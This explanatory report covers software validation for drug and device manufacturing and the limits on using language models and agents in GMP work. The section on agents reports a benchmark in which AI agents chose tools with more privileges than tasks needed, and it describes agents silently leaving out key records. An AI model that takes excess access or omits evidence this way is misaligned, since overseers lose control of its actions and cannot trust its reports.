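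| Unnamed manufacturer, production management software | Before and after a pilot | Installation work cut from four weeks to two; formal configuration checks from ten days to one | Industry–FDA CSV Team |
| Gilead, six systems dating from 2014 to 2018 | Actual effort against a retrospective estimate for the new method | Potential saving of 36%, or $423,000 | Industry–FDA CSV Team |
| Vericel, business planning software | An earlier, smaller scheduling system | More than 50% less time and spending; 90% fewer problems with test scripts | Moussally and colleagues |
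| ICU Medical, system not named | Old method against new | Test cycles 75% shorter; 95% fewer script and tester errors; 60% less spending on testing | Moussally and colleagues |

The companies counted their own results and presented them while the team was campaigning for the guidance. None of the comparisons used a control group, and most involved several changes at once. The unnamed manufacturer, for instance, also automated its tests and relied more on the supplier's validation. Its largest saving comes partly from reclassifying work, because 90% of the configuration work moved from formal testing to memos and ad hoc tests. Formal testing fell from ten days to one, but the slide does not include the total time.

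The fall in script errors is weak evidence of better testing, because a company that writes 90% fewer scripts should expect roughly 90% fewer mistakes in them regardless of how well it tests. Still, those mistakes had taken up a lot of time. Vericel attributed 80% of the issues in its earlier project to the test scripts.

Other figures are projections. Matlis reproduced the team's estimate that unscripted testing could save a $10 billion company with 100 systems $1.62 million a year by cutting the work per script from 14 hours to 2. At $90 an hour, a rate used elsewhere in the same table, saving that much would require 1,500 scripts a year, or 15 per system. The team also reported that its one-page record for the nonconformance spreadsheet took an hour, compared with five days for a traditional 25-page file. The one-page record was an earlier version of the FDA's sample, and it listed a tester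 called John Smith who found no errors.

Despite these weaknesses, the reports are consistent with one another, and writing far fewer documents very likely saves time. The best-supported claim for the new approach is that firms can validate some software with much less paperwork. How much a typical company saves is unknown.

### Evidence of more defects found

Boston Scientific's 1,196 test cases are the most striking example of wasted effort. Staff rehearsed the tests twice, corrected more than 200 errors in the protocols, ran the tests once formally and found no defects in the software. The team took this as proof that there had to be a better way. But the result could mean that the tests were poor or that the software was good, and the company reported no unscripted test of the same software that could show which.

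Only ICU Medical compared how many faults its old and new methods found. It appears to have reported that the old method found 50% fewer system issues than the new one. If that is right, it is the most important number in the case studies, because the purpose of testing is to find problems. But the percentage is hard to interpret without counts, since it could mean one issue versus two or 100 versus 200. The issues might also be serious or trivial, and the software tested under the new method might have had more of them.

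A fairer test would take relatively few resources. A company could give two teams the same software release and the same number of hours, ask one to write and run scripts and the other to explore the software, and compare the distinct faults each team found, weighted by severity. It could then count the faults that both teams missed and users later reported. None of these companies reported running such a test.

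### Evidence of better products

The table that Matlis reproduced lists "More robust software (safer product)" among the benefits of unscripted testing, but gives no figures for robustness or safety. In its slide on the one-page spreadsheet record, the team also states that product quality is equivalent or better, but the spreadsheet appears to be hypothetical. None of the case studies compares complaints, recalls, scrap or released defects before and after the change.

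The more plausible argument is that if validation costs less, firms can afford more automation and install updates sooner, which may improve their products. The team estimated that a streamlined approach would cut the work of producing one analytical report from 43 hours to 10.5. A quality manager might then look at trends more often, but someone would still have to act on them, and nobody measured whether anyone did.

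Recent claims also lack measurements. In Pharmaceutical Online's *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems*, published in September 2026, a vice president at the drug company GSK said that software assurance combined with AI lets teams cut long narrative documents. Asked why he was confident that nothing important was lost, he said the risk assessments, test results, approvals and traceability were still there. That is a sensible reason to expect no harm, but he offered no measurements. He was about to speak on the subject with the managing partner of Compliance Group, the consultancy on the joint team.

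### Who has adopted it

Even the saving in paperwork has reached only some firms. *Validation in Transition* (Gehring, Azzarella and colleagues, 2025) presented a survey of validation professionals in which 52% were not using computer software assurance and 23% were not familiar with it. Kneat, which sells validation software, ran the survey with oversight from two consultancies. Only 61% of the participants worked in life sciences. The rest included people in food and drink, to whom the FDA's device guidance does not apply, so adoption among device makers may be higher. Respondents named audit readiness as both their main challenge and their main goal.

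Wakeham and colleagues report a March 2024 poll of 71 respondents at a webinar for GAMP users in South Asia. Of these, 14% claimed a strong understanding of software assurance, 31% had no prior knowledge of it, and 55% were unclear how it differed from traditional validation. The confusion is understandable, because many firms have blended the two. In *Shifting from compliance to quality* (2022), KPMG's survey of 163 life-sciences professionals, a director at Bristol-Myers Squibb said that companies were applying software assurance within their existing validation framework. A firm may therefore report that it has adopted software assurance while most of its procedures stay the same.

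### Fear of inspectors

The joint team attributed the slow change mainly to fear of a "483", the form on which FDA investigators list problems they find at a site. One manufacturer told the team, "We are risk-based… everything is high risk!" The employee who signs the validation file might get into trouble for a missing script but rarely for an extra one, so too much testing can be the safe choice for that employee even when it wastes the company's money. ISPE partly blames firms' own internal audits, which can make staff intolerant of any risk, and calls the fear of regulatory inflexibility unwarranted.

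The joint team's slides list two successful audits, one by the British medicines regulator and one under an international audit programme for devices. Moussally and colleagues quote a company employee whose European auditor was impressed with the firm's risk-based approach. The auditor personally preferred the traditional language of operational qualification but accepted the firm's different wording once the employee explained it. He also said that other companies got into lots of arguments with him about this. These few reports come from firms whose audits went well and do not include accounts from the companies that had those arguments. They show that some inspectors will accept the approach, but a firm cannot tell from them how its own inspector will react.

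The FDA could have reduced the uncertainty earlier. At the 2022 webinar, its staff said they intended to train investigators on the new principles once the guidance was final, but that took nearly three more years. Until then, manufacturers had a draft that encouraged unscripted tests but no assurance that investigators had been trained to accept them.

Some critics feared the opposite problem, that firms would call their testing "risk-based" mainly to do less of it. *Industry seeks clarity, ICH Q9 alignment in FDA's device production software guidance* (Craven, 2022) reported a warning from the European Compliance Academy that companies might misunderstand the draft and lose control of their production and quality systems. Wakeham and colleagues object to suppliers that replace all their scripted tests with unscripted ones for speed and convenience, and advise manufacturers not to rely on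 such testing. Neither source describes a firm that came to harm this way. But when companies present the new method's success almost entirely in hours and dollars saved, a manager could easily take less testing to be the goal.

### Requests the FDA declined

Manufacturers and their associations asked for several changes to the draft that might have made them more confident. The FDA added definitions, more examples and a reference to its cybersecurity guidance, but did not bring the text closer to similar international guidance (Craven, 2025, *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*).

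ISPE and others wanted the FDA to use the terms and principles of ICH Q9, the risk guideline that drug makers already follow. Because the FDA kept its own, a company that makes both drugs and devices still has to explain its testing in two sets of terms. Some commenters also asked for a different title because they were concerned that the existing one might contradict the definition of a computerised system in PIC/S guidance, but the FDA kept the title in the 2025 text.

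The biotechnology company 23andMe made perhaps the most useful request, asking the FDA to state that methods such as unscripted testing fulfil the validation requirement, not just "help to fulfill" it. The final text describes testing activities that can provide evidence to fulfil the requirement, but still presents the risk-based approach as "helping to fulfill validation requirements". The legal difference may be small, but a validation manager already nervous about inspectors could take the softer wording as a reason to keep using scripted tests.

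ISPE also wanted the FDA to exempt tools that support software development and testing, arguing that having to validate them would discourage firms from using them. The agency exempted a debugger in one example but still expects firms to validate tools that automate testing before using them, even though it recommends automated testing.

### The growth of Annex 11

The FDA has been giving device makers more freedom over how they test, while European regulators have been writing more detailed expectations for drug makers. The draft revision of Annex 11 is 19 pages long, up from about four and a half, according to McGhee's summary of the talk by the Danish inspector Ib Alstrup. The additions cover topics such as access management, audit trails, up-to-date user requirements, security and cloud services.

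Length alone is a poor measure of how much testing a regulator wants. The FDA's guidance is even longer, largely because of its worked examples, and the current Annex 11 dates from 2011, when far fewer factories relied on cloud software. Alstrup said risk management was central to the revision and that regulators would accept other practices that give equivalent assurance. A drug maker could presumably satisfy the new annex with a sensible mix of scripted and exploratory tests.

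The two regulators seem to worry about different mistakes. FDA officials and the joint team complained mostly about firms that documented too much, while Alstrup's warning was about a company that had not validated a critical system at all. Advice that helps one kind of firm could make the other worse. A company that sells in both markets and wants a single validation procedure may well follow the more detailed text, Annex 11, which could keep some scripted tests in use in American factories too.

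### Exploratory testing of AI tools

Exploratory testing suits a language model because nobody can list in advance everything that people will type into it. A tester can describe the overheated dryer in technical language, then as a tired operator might, and see whether the proposed severity changes. If it does, the tester can find out which words caused the change. Error guessing is useful too. At Bhandari's client, a tester who knew that the training data came from a sterile site might have tried a few packaging deviations and found the problem months earlier.

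The one-page record needs some changes for an AI model. A later reader can roughly understand a spreadsheet test from "update data: passed", but a model may answer the same question differently the next day, so the factory should keep the exact request, the full answer, the settings and the model version. Software can log most of this automatically, in line with the FDA's preference for digital records. The tester should also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, as the FDA suggests for exploratory testing, because a fluent answer can look acceptable to someone who has not decided what a good one would contain.

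A factory that applied the spreadsheet grid to a general-purpose model could test it too lightly. A model used as supplied would fall in the first column and get the lightest testing, on the assumption that its supplier and other customers have already tested the relevant function. Millions of people may have used the model, but probably none have checked how it grades this factory's deviations. When choosing tests, the factory should treat its use of the model as custom-built, even if it has written only one paragraph of instructions.

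The factory cannot learn how often the model is wrong from a few exploratory sessions, even good ones. If a tester tries 40 difficult descriptions and the model grades six too low, the 15% failure rate applies only to cases the tester chose because they seemed likely to cause trouble. The rate for ordinary deviations could be far lower. If the model grades all 40 correctly, the tester may have guessed wrong about which descriptions it would misgrade. To estimate the error rate in daily use, the factory has to compare the model's grades with its specialists' grades on a representative sample of ordinary deviations.

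## Writing an intended use for a general-purpose model

A sample of deviations can only be representative of a particular job, so before the tablet factory compares the model's grades with its specialists', it has to write down which deviations the model will grade, who will see the grades and what they will do with them.

Validation produces evidence for a stated use, and that use is unusually hard to define for a general-purpose model. In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks manufacturers to describe in detail the tasks a model will assist or automate. They should also characterise the data it will receive, including "all common and rare variations", which PIC/S calls the input sample space. An expert in the process takes responsibility for the description, and the firm approves it before acceptance testing starts. For a camera that inspects tablets, an expert can list the shapes, colours, lighting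 conditions and defects. But a chat assistant accepts any request, from a spelling query to a question about a contaminated batch, so nobody can list its inputs or even its tasks.

PIC/S did not write this provision with chat assistants in mind. The draft would exclude language models from critical applications, and it suggests only that firms may consider its principles for other uses. A factory that describes its assistant this way is voluntarily following good practice.

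### The spreadsheet precedent

The FDA explains intended use with a kind of open-ended software that manufacturers already use, the commercial spreadsheet. In its example, staff only type in time and temperature readings from a curing process, which hardens a material. The process risk is low, and a successful supplier assessment and correct installation and configuration may be all the evidence the manufacturer needs. If somebody then adds a formula that calculates statistics from the readings to monitor whether the process is performing properly, the manufacturer might have to do more validation, even though the program is the same.

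Much of this also applies to language models. The spreadsheet's supplier could not know that a customer would use it to monitor a curing process, and the customer does not have to validate every spreadsheet function. The factory can likewise validate each job it gives the language model, rather than the whole product.

An instruction to a language model is harder to check than a spreadsheet formula. A colleague can read the formula and confirm the result with a calculator. The formula will give the same result for the same readings tomorrow, and the factory can lock the cell. Reading an instruction to a language model does not show what the model will do with it. Changing "classify this deviation" to "is this deviation serious?" may change the grades, and the factory can only find out by running both versions on the same cases. In an open chat window, each user writes their own version of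 the instruction.

The FDA's function-by-function approach is easy to apply to a spreadsheet, where entering a number and writing a formula are visibly different features. A chat window has one text box for everything, so the factory has to separate the model's uses by the tasks in its own process. The FDA defines an operation as several functions applied together to do practical work, which allows for this approach. The agency has not applied the term to a language model, but "grading deviations from the drying room" would fit the definition even though no menu lists it.

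### Autonomy in the GAMP guide

ISPE (2025) published the *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* in July for use alongside GAMP 5. In Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, two of the guide's leaders say it covers everything from rule-based systems to large language models. They favour a risk-based approach to all these systems and contrast it with the firmer limits European regulators have set on acceptable uses.

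*The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) was written by the people who led the work on the guide. It describes how firms once trained models from scratch on specific data, later adapted more general models, and now often give a general-purpose model written instructions and relevant documents. This helps explain why intended uses have become harder to define. A firm that trained its own classifier had to define the job because it had to choose the data and the possible answers, but a firm using a general-purpose model can type an instruction without defining the job first.

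The guide sorts AI systems into five stages of autonomy:

1. The system runs alongside the process, and nobody uses it to make decisions.
2. It supports decisions, and a person actively decides on every output.
3. It carries out a step of the process, and a user controls and corrects it.
4. It controls itself and calls a person when an input or output falls outside a specified range.
5. It controls and corrects itself.

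An intended use should make the stage clear, because "grades deviations" could describe a system at any stage. The stage does not measure potential harm. A stage 3 assistant that polishes emails can do little damage, while a stage 2 assistant that advises on batch release might contribute to patient harm. Stage 4 requires a specified range of inputs, which an open chat window does not have.

### Listing the permitted uses

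The most cautious approach is to approve particular uses and forbid everything else. USDM, a consultancy that helps life-sciences companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, says Claude can "potentially, but not by default" be used in regulated work. It expects each approved use to have a risk rationale, a list of data sources and access limits, a defined reviewer, and a record of whether the reviewer accepted, revised, rejected or escalated the output. Where the company controls a repeatable instruction, it should also record the instruction's version.

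Anthropic acknowledges that the regulations set a standard that "most general-purpose AI deployments weren't designed to clear". Its deployment guide for life-sciences organisations begins by identifying "high-impact" use cases. A company that chooses uses for their value still has to assess what would happen if the model were wrong in each one.

The entries on the list also need to be narrow. Drapeau (2026), a consultant, argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that "deviation management" is too broad to count as a use. Determining a probable root cause from closed deviations is a separate use from finding and summarising them for an investigator, and it needs much stronger evidence. Drapeau would qualify each combination of person, system, version and use, and reassess it when any of the four changes. Applied literally, this would give a factory with 20 reviewers,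 six uses and four model updates a year 120 combinations and 480 reassessments a year.

A list shows what the firm has evidence for, but it does not stop anybody from typing something else. An investigator allowed to ask for a summary can ask for the root cause in the next message. If the list is too short to be useful, staff may turn to a chatbot on their phones. Neither USDM nor Drapeau offers figures on how well employees keep to such lists.

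### Qualifying one platform

A firm with many uses for a model can avoid repeating some work by qualifying a shared platform once and then validating each use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a version of this for cloud services, in which the firm assesses the supplier, builds a controlled environment and gives development teams qualified components. *A guide to building AI agents in GxP environments*, AWS advice reposted by HKU SPACE, suggests automating the setup so that installation qualification is repeatable, and bases acceptance criteria on the intended use. (GxP is the collective name for GMP and related rules.)

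In *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) would let a firm use a standard language-model component at several sites under central control. The firm would still assess whether each new process or site falls within the intended use, including whether the model can handle the language. That assessment might have caught the problem at Bhandari's packaging site, where the model graded deviations badly even though the platform could have been working properly.

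The tablet factory could test log-ins, access rights, backups and logging once for all six uses it has in mind. It would still need separate evidence that the model's severity grades are right. This approach has two risks that its proponents don't dwell on. Employees who hear that "the assistant is qualified" may assume they can use it for anything. A single model update can also affect every use at once, so the factory needs a register of the uses that depend on each component.

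### Tiering by the destination of the output

A third option is to set controls according to where an answer goes and what it can change, regardless of the task. Arif Azad, a validation director at Pfizer, suggests in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* that controls may be lighter when a tool only organises information. For new uses, he would start with a model that drafts, summarises, flags or prioritises while a qualified person decides. Bioprocess Online (2025) also recommended basing the depth of validation on what an AI function can affect, but it classed automated documentation as lower-risk. In a drug factory, a document may be the instruction for making the next batch, so the risk can't be judged from the label "documentation" alone.

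This approach suits a general-purpose model better than its proponents say. Users can ask the model for almost anything, but its answers can go to relatively few places: an ordinary email, a quality record, another computer system or someone working at a machine. The factory can cover tasks that nobody thought to list by setting a tier for each destination.

An answer can affect the process without entering any record. Suppose an operator asks the assistant whether twenty minutes at 70 °C matters, reads that it probably doesn't, and carries on. No document changes, but the batch may now be bad. The reader therefore has to count as a destination for the model's output, and a terminal in the drying room needs tighter limits than the same assistant in the accounts office.

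In an interview with O'Connell (2026), *Building Trust In AI For Computerized System Validation*, Frank Henrichmann, who chairs the GAMP Global Steering Committee, instead sorts outputs by how far a person can derive them from a source and reproduce them independently. Anyone can check a list of missing references against the document. Whether a deviation is significant is a judgement, so people have to put more effort into reviewing the answer. A factory could use the destination to judge how much an error matters and Henrichmann's measure to judge how easily a reviewer could find it.

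### Restricting the tool

The factory can also restrict the assistant until its uses are few enough to list. Bechmann and Albrechtsen propose guardrails that check batch numbers, impose templates, confine queries to the intended context and compare new inputs statistically with those used in validation. EY's *AI in GMP* recommends fixing the structure of the instructions and the data sources, logging the outputs and validating the governed system around the model. Exponent (2026), another consultancy, suggests restricting inputs to controlled information and keeping AI to administrative or low-risk tasks.

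Of the four approaches, only this one blocks some unapproved uses, but a guardrail that classifies free text makes mistakes. Suppose staff send 2,000 requests a month, 20 of them for unapproved uses, and the guardrail catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It would stop 18 unapproved requests, miss two and block about 40 legitimate ones. Employees would see more than twice as many wrong refusals as correct ones, and would soon learn to reword a request until it got through.

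Replacing the text box with buttons is more reliable. A button marked "Draft report" can send a fixed instruction with the selected deviation record, so the user cannot ask for anything else and the factory can count the uses by counting the buttons.

Even when the task is fixed, the input varies because the operator's account is free text. The factory can't list every possible account, but it can describe the range by characteristics such as site, equipment, product, language and type of fault. PIC/S suggests dividing inputs into subgroups by similar characteristics. The factory can then test the model on each subgroup and reject records that clearly fall outside the range.

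These restrictions remove much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive. A sensible compromise, which none of these sources describes in full, would combine all four approaches. The factory would qualify one platform and keep the open chat window for ordinary office work. Any use whose output enters a quality record or guides work on the factory floor would get its own button, approved intended use and evidence.

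### A company assistant with six jobs

The table applies that compromise to the tablet factory. The tiers borrow the FDA's wording for devices and are illustrations, not regulatory rulings.

| Job | Tier | Intended use | Limit | How the factory enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish an email | Outside validation | Improve the wording of business emails that are not quality records | No quality records or decisions | Open chat has no connection to quality systems; training; log checks |
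| Summarise a procedure for an operator | Not high, if the operator works from the procedure itself | Help a trained operator find the right passage in an approved procedure, which the operator then reads and follows | Current procedures only; no machine settings in the summary | Search covers only the approved library; a filter rejects summaries that contain numbers; the screen shows the original passage |
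| Draft a deviation report | Not high | Turn facts entered by the investigator into a draft, which the investigator checks against the record | No severity, cause or new facts | Button with a fixed instruction; no fields for severity or cause; only the investigator can submit |
| Propose a severity | High, until the factory has measured how well specialists catch errors | Propose low, medium or high for a tablet-production deviation written in English, after a specialist has graded it | This factory's deviations only; specialist grades first | Software rejects other sites' records and hides the proposal until the specialist saves a grade |
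| Write test scripts for the deviation database | Not high for most functions | Draft test cases from approved requirements for a tester to correct, approve and run | Test environment only; no approval rights | The assistant has no account in the live database; a tester must approve each case |
| Say whether a batch may be released | High; forbidden | None: the assistant refers release questions to the quality unit | No advice on release | No access to batch data; a filter refuses such questions; the batch system accepts release only from authorised people |

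Several of the sentences specify who checks the output and what that person has to do. PIC/S asks for this when a firm has reduced its testing of a model because a person makes the decision. Without that detail, an investigator might assume that someone else had compared the draft with the record.

The factory can reliably enforce some limits, such as keeping the severity field out of the report template, but software can't catch every invented fact. It can highlight any batch number, date or temperature in the draft that does not appear in the record. The investigator has to catch the rest, including a sentence that changes "the alarm may have sounded" to "the alarm sounded".

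The email entry also has an unclear boundary. An email asking a supplier to confirm a delivery date is ordinary business, but one agreeing to accept a raw material outside its specification records a quality decision. Users have to be trained to recognize the difference, because the assistant's screen looks the same in both cases.

The specialist grades severity first so that the model can challenge that grade. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025), an article based on expert interviews, recommends using language models in deviation and CAPA work as devil's advocates, not decision-makers. If the specialist chose "low" and the model proposes "high", the specialist has a reason to review the grade.

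Forbidding release advice is easy to justify. In the interview *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems*, a GSK vice president lists release among the decisions that always need human approval, however confident the AI output. His list also includes the intended use, so the factory should not let the assistant approve its own. The factory also has to test the ban, because a filter that blocks "May I release batch 4471?" might allow "Would anything about batch 4471 worry you?" Denying the model access to batch data is a stronger control, although an employee could still paste the data in. The batch system's permissions are the last safeguard, but they cannot stop a manager from being influenced by the answer.

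### AI-written test scripts

Writing test scripts looks like one of the safest tasks for the assistant. Stockton and colleagues place language-model support for validation at stage 3 and see no direct effect on patient safety. They suggest a model can draft a validation package in minutes instead of weeks.

According to O'Connell's interview with Henrichmann, a test generator should receive an approved requirement, the specifications, the risk assessment, the system's configuration and the company's templates. A request to "test the database" is not enough on its own. Earlier test cases and defect histories help the generator reflect how the company works. It uses all this material to draft preconditions, steps, expected results and acceptance criteria.

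The quality of the requirement limits the quality of the test. Henrichmann warns that a model given the requirement "the system shall have an audit trail" may write a plausible test that only confirms that an audit trail exists. The factory also needs to know whether the trail records every change, identifies who made it and resists tampering. A second AI tool that matches requirements to tests might then find "audit trail" in both and report that the requirement is covered.

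In a related FDA example, a tool turns a user's on-screen actions into scripts for testing later changes to a production system's interface. The manufacturer rates the tool as low risk because it runs in a separate test environment, where a failure may delay updates but should not foreseeably compromise safety. That reasoning covers a tool that crashes or produces scripts that don't run, but not one that produces a script that runs without errors and checks too little. The separate environment doesn't protect against that failure, because any fault the script misses moves into the live system with the software.

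The tier for AI-written scripts should therefore depend on the function they test, although the agency does not make this argument. A weak test of a colour setting does little harm. For a prompt in the deviation database about recalling distributed product, an expert should decide which cases matter before seeing the assistant's draft. The GSK vice president describes tools that generate and run scripts with minimal setup, followed by human review at the end of the testing cycle. By then, the reviewer has a long list of passes and can easily overlook a missing test.

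Henrichmann recommends trying the tool on validation packages the company has already completed and trusts. The factory could go further and put ten known faults into a test copy of the database. If the old scripts find eight and the assistant's scripts find five, the assistant has saved time but made the testing less effective, and a count of finished scripts would not show this. Henrichmann also cautions against relying on a second model to check the first unless the two are independent, because similar models can miss the same errors.

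### A seventh job in the logs

Suppose the factory reviews three months of logs from the open chat, containing 8,000 requests. In 40 of them, night-shift supervisors pasted in operators' notes in Portuguese and asked for an English translation. They then copied many of the translations into the deviation form. Nobody had listed translation as a use, and the supervisors had thought it was much like polishing an email.

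The factory could easily have missed these requests because they make up only 0.5% of the total. A random sample of 200 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and a sample of 600 would have about a 95% chance. It would be quicker to search for batch numbers and equipment names, which rarely belong in office emails. The factory could also search its quality records for passages that match logged answers, which would show where the translations went.

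PIC/S includes regular monitoring of whether inputs remain within the intended use among its draft provisions. An unlisted use is more than a statistical drift, however, because the factory may already have relied on the output. It should treat the discovery as a deviation and take these steps:

1. Stop the use, or allow it only if a bilingual colleague checks every translation.
2. Identify the affected records and compare the English with the original notes, starting with batches that have not yet shipped and then those already on sale. If "the granules stuck to the wall" became "the granules came out slowly", somebody may need to grade the deviation again.
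3. Ask the supervisors why they did it. Perhaps the form accepts only English, and many operators write more clearly in Portuguese.
4. Either provide another solution, such as a Portuguese form and a qualified translator, or put translation through change control as a new use with its own tier, limits and tests.

If the factory approves translation, the intended use might read: "Translate operators' accounts of deviations from Portuguese into English for a bilingual investigator to check, keeping the original in the record." This use should start in a high tier because a mistranslation could mislead both the severity model and the specialist. The factory must also revisit the severity model's description, which covers accounts written in English. Translated accounts may omit details or use odd phrases, so they form a new subgroup that needs testing.

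Some discoveries will involve more than a few supervisors solving a practical problem. Henrichmann warns that pilots drift into production use without change control "surprisingly often", so the logs may show a whole department relying on a tool that the quality unit believes is still under evaluation.

The logs cover only the company's assistant. If the factory punishes the supervisors for reasonably trying to help operators describe a problem, someone may do the next translation on their own phone, where the factory cannot find it.

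### Agents that choose their own steps

An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, often by using other software. An agent asked to investigate the hot dryer might read the deviation record, search ten years of past events, draft a report, open a CAPA and send it to an engineer. An intended use that mentions only the report would leave out most of what the agent does. The intended use has to limit the agent's actions as well as its outputs.

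Drapeau (2026), in *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority*, separates six kinds of authority that a firm might give an agent. Applied to the dryer, a cautious set of permissions could look like this:

| Authority | Example | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the temperature log and past deviations | Yes, read-only |
| Interpret | Identify a possible pattern of sensor failures | Yes, as a hypothesis in the draft |
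| Recommend | Suggest a CAPA | Yes, to the investigator |
| Decide | Set the severity | No |
| Execute | Open the CAPA or assign work | No |
| Approve | Close the investigation | No |

Drapeau calls the permitted set an "authority envelope". It should also state which systems the agent may use, when it must stop and ask, and who remains accountable. If the factory later lets the same agent open CAPAs, that is a new intended use, even if the model, instructions and users stay the same.

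The factory should enforce these limits through permissions, not just written instructions, because an agent that cannot open a CAPA is safer than one told not to. A quality director who starts an agent may have authority to change almost any record, but the agent should not inherit that authority. Drapeau cites preliminary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends giving an agent its own permissions and only those it needs. He also cites ToolPrivBench, a June 2026 test in which agents commonly chose tools with more privileges than a task required. They did so more often after a temporary tool failure, and general safety training did not reliably prevent it.

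Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent all harm, because the agent can still choose badly among permitted actions. In Drapeau's example, an agent searches ten years of deviations and presents five as relevant. A reviewer can check those five carefully without learning that the agent left out a sixth, which mattered most. The agent only read records, as its permissions allowed, but its selection may have determined the investigation's conclusion.

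EY compares agents with advanced process control, which has long adjusted manufacturing processes automatically within validated limits. The comparison supports giving software some autonomy, but EY acknowledges that the older systems are deterministic while agents are probabilistic. The limits also differ in kind, because an engineer can require a controller to keep a dryer between 55 and 65 °C, but no such range defines which past deviations are "relevant".

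EY would require that people can trace why the agent included some data and left out other data. Logs can show which searches the agent ran and which records it opened, but may not show why it ignored a record. For the dryer, the factory could take the choice away from the agent by having conventional software retrieve every deviation involving that dryer or the same type of sensor. The agent would then summarise them all. The investigator would receive the full list with the summary and could see at once if the agent had left one out.

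## Checking whether a generative model may be used in critical manufacturing

European regulators may prohibit using a language model for some of the tablet factory's work, however tightly the factory limits its assistant. The July 2025 draft of Annex 22 would bar generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content, from critical applications. The stated reason is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. This reason is weaker than it looks, because engineers can now make a language model give identical answers to the same question. There are better reasons for caution, and the drafters have been considering whether those reasons justify a ban or only strict conditions.

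### The scope clause

PIC/S requires a model in a critical application to be static, so the parameters it learned in training stay fixed during use. The model must also be deterministic, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs.

| Model | Example | Critical use | Non-critical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | A camera system, frozen after training, that rejects chipped tablets | Allowed if it meets the annex's requirements | Outside the annex |
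| Dynamic | A camera system that goes on learning from each day's tablets | "Should not be used" | Not addressed |
| Probabilistic | A model that may grade the same deviation "low" today and "medium" tomorrow | "Should not be used" | Not addressed |
| Generative AI, including language models | The factory's assistant | "Should not be used" | Qualified staff must ensure that the outputs suit the intended use |

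The exclusion of generative AI doesn't quite follow from the two conditions, although PIC/S introduces it with the words "Following the above". Most language models are static, because their parameters normally stay fixed while people use them. The exclusion therefore depends on determinism, and a factory that made its static model deterministic would meet both conditions. But PIC/S also excludes language models by name, so a cautious firm should assume that they are excluded even if they meet both conditions.

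The glossary defines "static" but not "deterministic", "generative AI" or "critical", which leaves some cases unclear. A supplier could retrain a language model so that it can only choose between low, medium and high. The model would no longer generate text, and the factory could reasonably call it a classifier. Or the assistant might look up similar events in a growing database of past deviations. Its answers would then change as staff add records, although its parameters would not. The model is static under the glossary's definition, but the scope clause describes static models as ones that do not adapt "by incorporating new data", so an inspector might conclude that this one is not static.

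### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Suppose the model gives "low" a probability of 55% for the hot dryer, "medium" 40% and "high" 5%. Two runs would then match about 47% of the time (0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05²).

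The factory can turn sampling off, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the same question will often still get different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that kept only three significant digits and added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would get 1,000, because it would round away each 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks, and every later token then builds on a different text.

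Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). With sampling off, they sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers matched. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

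A factory that runs its own model could therefore meet the condition as PIC/S wrote it, but one that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually depends on the supplier to make that possible.

### What repeatability is worth

Repeatability lets an investigator rerun a two-year-old case and see the answer the specialist received, provided the factory has kept the same model and software. When an answer changes after an update, testers can also attribute the change to the update rather than to chance.

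Determinism does not make an answer correct. The tool at Bhandari's packaging site gave one site's deviations consistently low scores, and more consistency would not have helped. Determinism also does not keep the answer stable when the wording changes. If one operator writes "the dryer ran hot" and another writes "the granules overheated", a deterministic model receives two different inputs and may consistently give them different grades. No two operators write identical accounts, so the factory will rarely benefit from the guarantee that PIC/S asks for in daily work. The same applies to the camera that PIC/S would allow, since two photographs of one tablet are never identical.

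Turning sampling off can even hide uncertainty in a model's answer. In the dryer example, the model outputs "low" every time, though "medium" was nearly as probable. With sampling on, five runs would probably have produced both answers, alerting the specialist to the uncertainty.

Variation alone has never disqualified a process from GMP either. Drapeau points out that drug makers validate potency tests that use living cells, whose results vary by nature, and rely on people, who vary much more. They establish how much variation to expect, set limits and monitor it. In his view, language models are difficult because they combine varying answers with training data the buyer may be unable to inspect, confidence signals that don't match how accurate the answers are, reasoning nobody can reliably reconstruct, and changes the supplier controls. Fixing the order of addition removes the variation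 but none of the other problems.

### Keeping the exclusion

In December 2025 the Danish inspector Ib Alstrup said the drafters were debating whether to keep the exclusion, allow language models under human review, or allow them behind guardrails. The two concerns in McGhee's summary of Alstrup's talk have little to do with determinism. They are hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes with confidence, and training that teaches models to answer when they should admit that they don't know.

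A better reason for an exclusion is that a language model's mistakes tend to look like its correct work, whereas a broken sensor often gives an absurd reading. Another is that several other controls in the annex are written for models that a factory can examine. Drapeau gives the example of the rule that developers must never have used the test data in training, which a buyer cannot prove for a model trained on much of the internet. If the drafters deleted only the exclusion, they would admit models that could not meet the remaining requirements.

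Compliance with an exclusion is also easy to check. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a factory uses a language model to grade deviations, but judging an argument that the risk is acceptable takes longer and needs more expertise.

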